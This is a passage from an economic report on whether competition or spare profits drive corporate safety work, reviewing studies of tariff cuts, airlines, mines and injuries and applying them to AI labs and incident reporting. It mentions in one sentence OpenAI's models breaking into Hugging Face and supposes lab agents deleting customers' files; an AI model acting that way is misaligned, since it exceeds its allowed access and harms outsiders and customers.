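Several studies find that companies behave better when they face more competition, which is the opposite of what we would expect if good conduct came mainly from having spare money. *When Necessity Becomes a Virtue* (Fernández-Kranz and Santaló, 2010) reports that companies in more competitive industries have better social ratings and pollute less, and that ratings improve when imports take a larger share of a market. Ratings also vary more between companies in competitive industries, as they would if some companies used responsibility to stand out. But competitive industries differ from concentrated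 ones in many other ways, so a simple comparison between them is weak evidence that competition improves conduct.

*Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Flammer, 2015) dealt with this problem by studying 34 large cuts in US import tariffs. The average tariff fell from 2.6 to 1.3 percent, which exposed American manufacturers to more foreign competition. Flammer paired each of 254 affected companies with a similar one that had not faced a large cut, and compared their KLD ratings over the three years before and after. The affected companies added 0.3 to 0.4 more strengths (KLD's term for good practices) than the others, or 18 to 23 percent of their starting average of 1.75.

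The improvement went mostly to people the companies needed.

| Group that benefits | Extra strengths | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 0.173 | 47% |
| Customers | 0.134 | 37% |
| Environment | 0.057 | 16% |
| Society at large | 0.001 | 0% |

The effect was also more than twice as large at companies that sell to consumers as at companies that sell to other businesses. The main weakness of Flammer's study for this report is that its measure counts good practices and ignores bad ones, so a company that introduced child care while its factories became more dangerous would appear to have improved.

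In *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility*, Ding, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied how companies responded to changes in competition law in 48 countries between 2002 and 2015. They found that companies did more for workers, suppliers and customers when competition increased, especially in countries where people expect such behavior.

### How both sets of findings can hold

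Competition can lead a firm to fund safety work that keeps customers, but work that doesn't earn back its cost depends on slack. Suppose the invented lab is considering two safety projects that cost 5 each. One stops its agents from deleting customers' files, and would save 7 in gross profit by keeping customers who would otherwise leave. The other tests whether its models could help somebody make a biological weapon, and would save only 1. The lab should do the first project whether or not it is making a profit, as long as it can raise the 5. The second has a net cost of 4, so the lab will do it only if it has that much to spare and its managers want to spend it that way.

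Suppose competition increases. Customers can leave more easily, so preventing deleted files might save 10 instead of 7. Prices also fall, and the lab no longer has the 4 it needs for the weapons tests. A rating based on what customers and employees notice would go up, even though people outside the company would be less safe.

Flammer's figures fit this account well, because almost none of the improvement reached society at large. The injury studies fit it less well. Injuries cost a company money through higher wages, lost working time and insurance. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate the cost at roughly $99,000 per injury, though they caution against taking the number too seriously. So some of the companies that neglected safety when they were short of cash were probably giving up work that would eventually have paid for itself, and slack helped because it let companies wait for the return.

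So the evidence for slack shows that shortages of money make firms less safe, particularly small airlines and companies with heavy debts, but not that firms with plenty of money spend on safety measures that will never pay for themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both have enough money for now. If they behave like the companies in these studies, another few billion dollars of profit would change their safety work much less than running short of money would.

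### Which findings carry over to AI labs

A plane crash kills the airline's own passengers and crew and destroys its aircraft. Rose notes that passengers, employees and insurers have strong reasons to penalize a careless airline. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Competition should therefore improve a model's reliability more than its protection against misuse.

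Staff could partly make up for this. Employees gained the most in Flammer's study, presumably because companies were competing for them. Some AI researchers want their employer to protect strangers, and a lab that would otherwise lose them has a commercial reason to listen to them, whether or not it is profitable. Their influence is weaker if the rival labs they could join are no more careful.

AI accidents are also harder to see than plane crashes. Even airlines seem to have reported fewer incidents when nobody could check. Rose found that foreign flights had only 1 to 5 percent of the incident reports she would have expected from similar domestic flights, and she suspected underreporting. A lab may never publish its worst test results. Chiu and Sharfman's results suggest that a rich lab under little scrutiny would not spend much of its money on safety. Requiring labs to report incidents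 could improve safety partly by letting customers and employees react to them.

For the most serious accidents, there may be no record to learn from. Rose needed 30 years of data to detect a modest effect in an industry where the average airline had more than one accident a year. Nobody could use that method to find out whether profits make an AI catastrophe less likely.

Regulation limits how far an airline, mine or nuclear plant can cut its safety spending. Federal inspectors visit US mines regularly, and the nuclear regulator can shut down a reactor. The maximum fine for a violation of California's AI law, SB 53, equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That is too small to give a lab the reason for caution that Hausman describes. Losing customers might, if the accident were public and customers could switch to a safer provider.

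Weak regulation could also make a lab's safety depend more on its finances. Rose had two explanations for why profits seemed to matter to safety at small airlines but not at large ones. If large airlines were safe because they had enough money, then safety at large AI labs should not depend on profit either. If large airlines were safe because inspectors left them little choice, a lightly regulated lab might behave more like a small airline and cut safety work in a bad year. Rose could not tell which explanation was right, so her study is consistent with either prediction.

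The biggest difference between these industries and frontier AI is the value of being first. An airline that grounds a plane for a week loses a week of ticket sales, and the metal a mine leaves in the ground will still be there next year. A lab that waits may also lose its lead and part of its later business. Even mines, which lose little by waiting, became more dangerous when prices were high. The pressure to move quickly should be stronger at a lab, since its revenue and its losses from delay both come from customers' demand for better models.

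Among AI companies, Google and Meta are most like a mine with a profitable sister operation, because advertising gives them cash that doesn't depend on their next model. By the logic of the mining study, they should find it easier than OpenAI or Anthropic to be careful. That holds only while rivals' models don't threaten their advertising business. Google was cautious with its own chatbot until ChatGPT gave people an alternative to its search engine.
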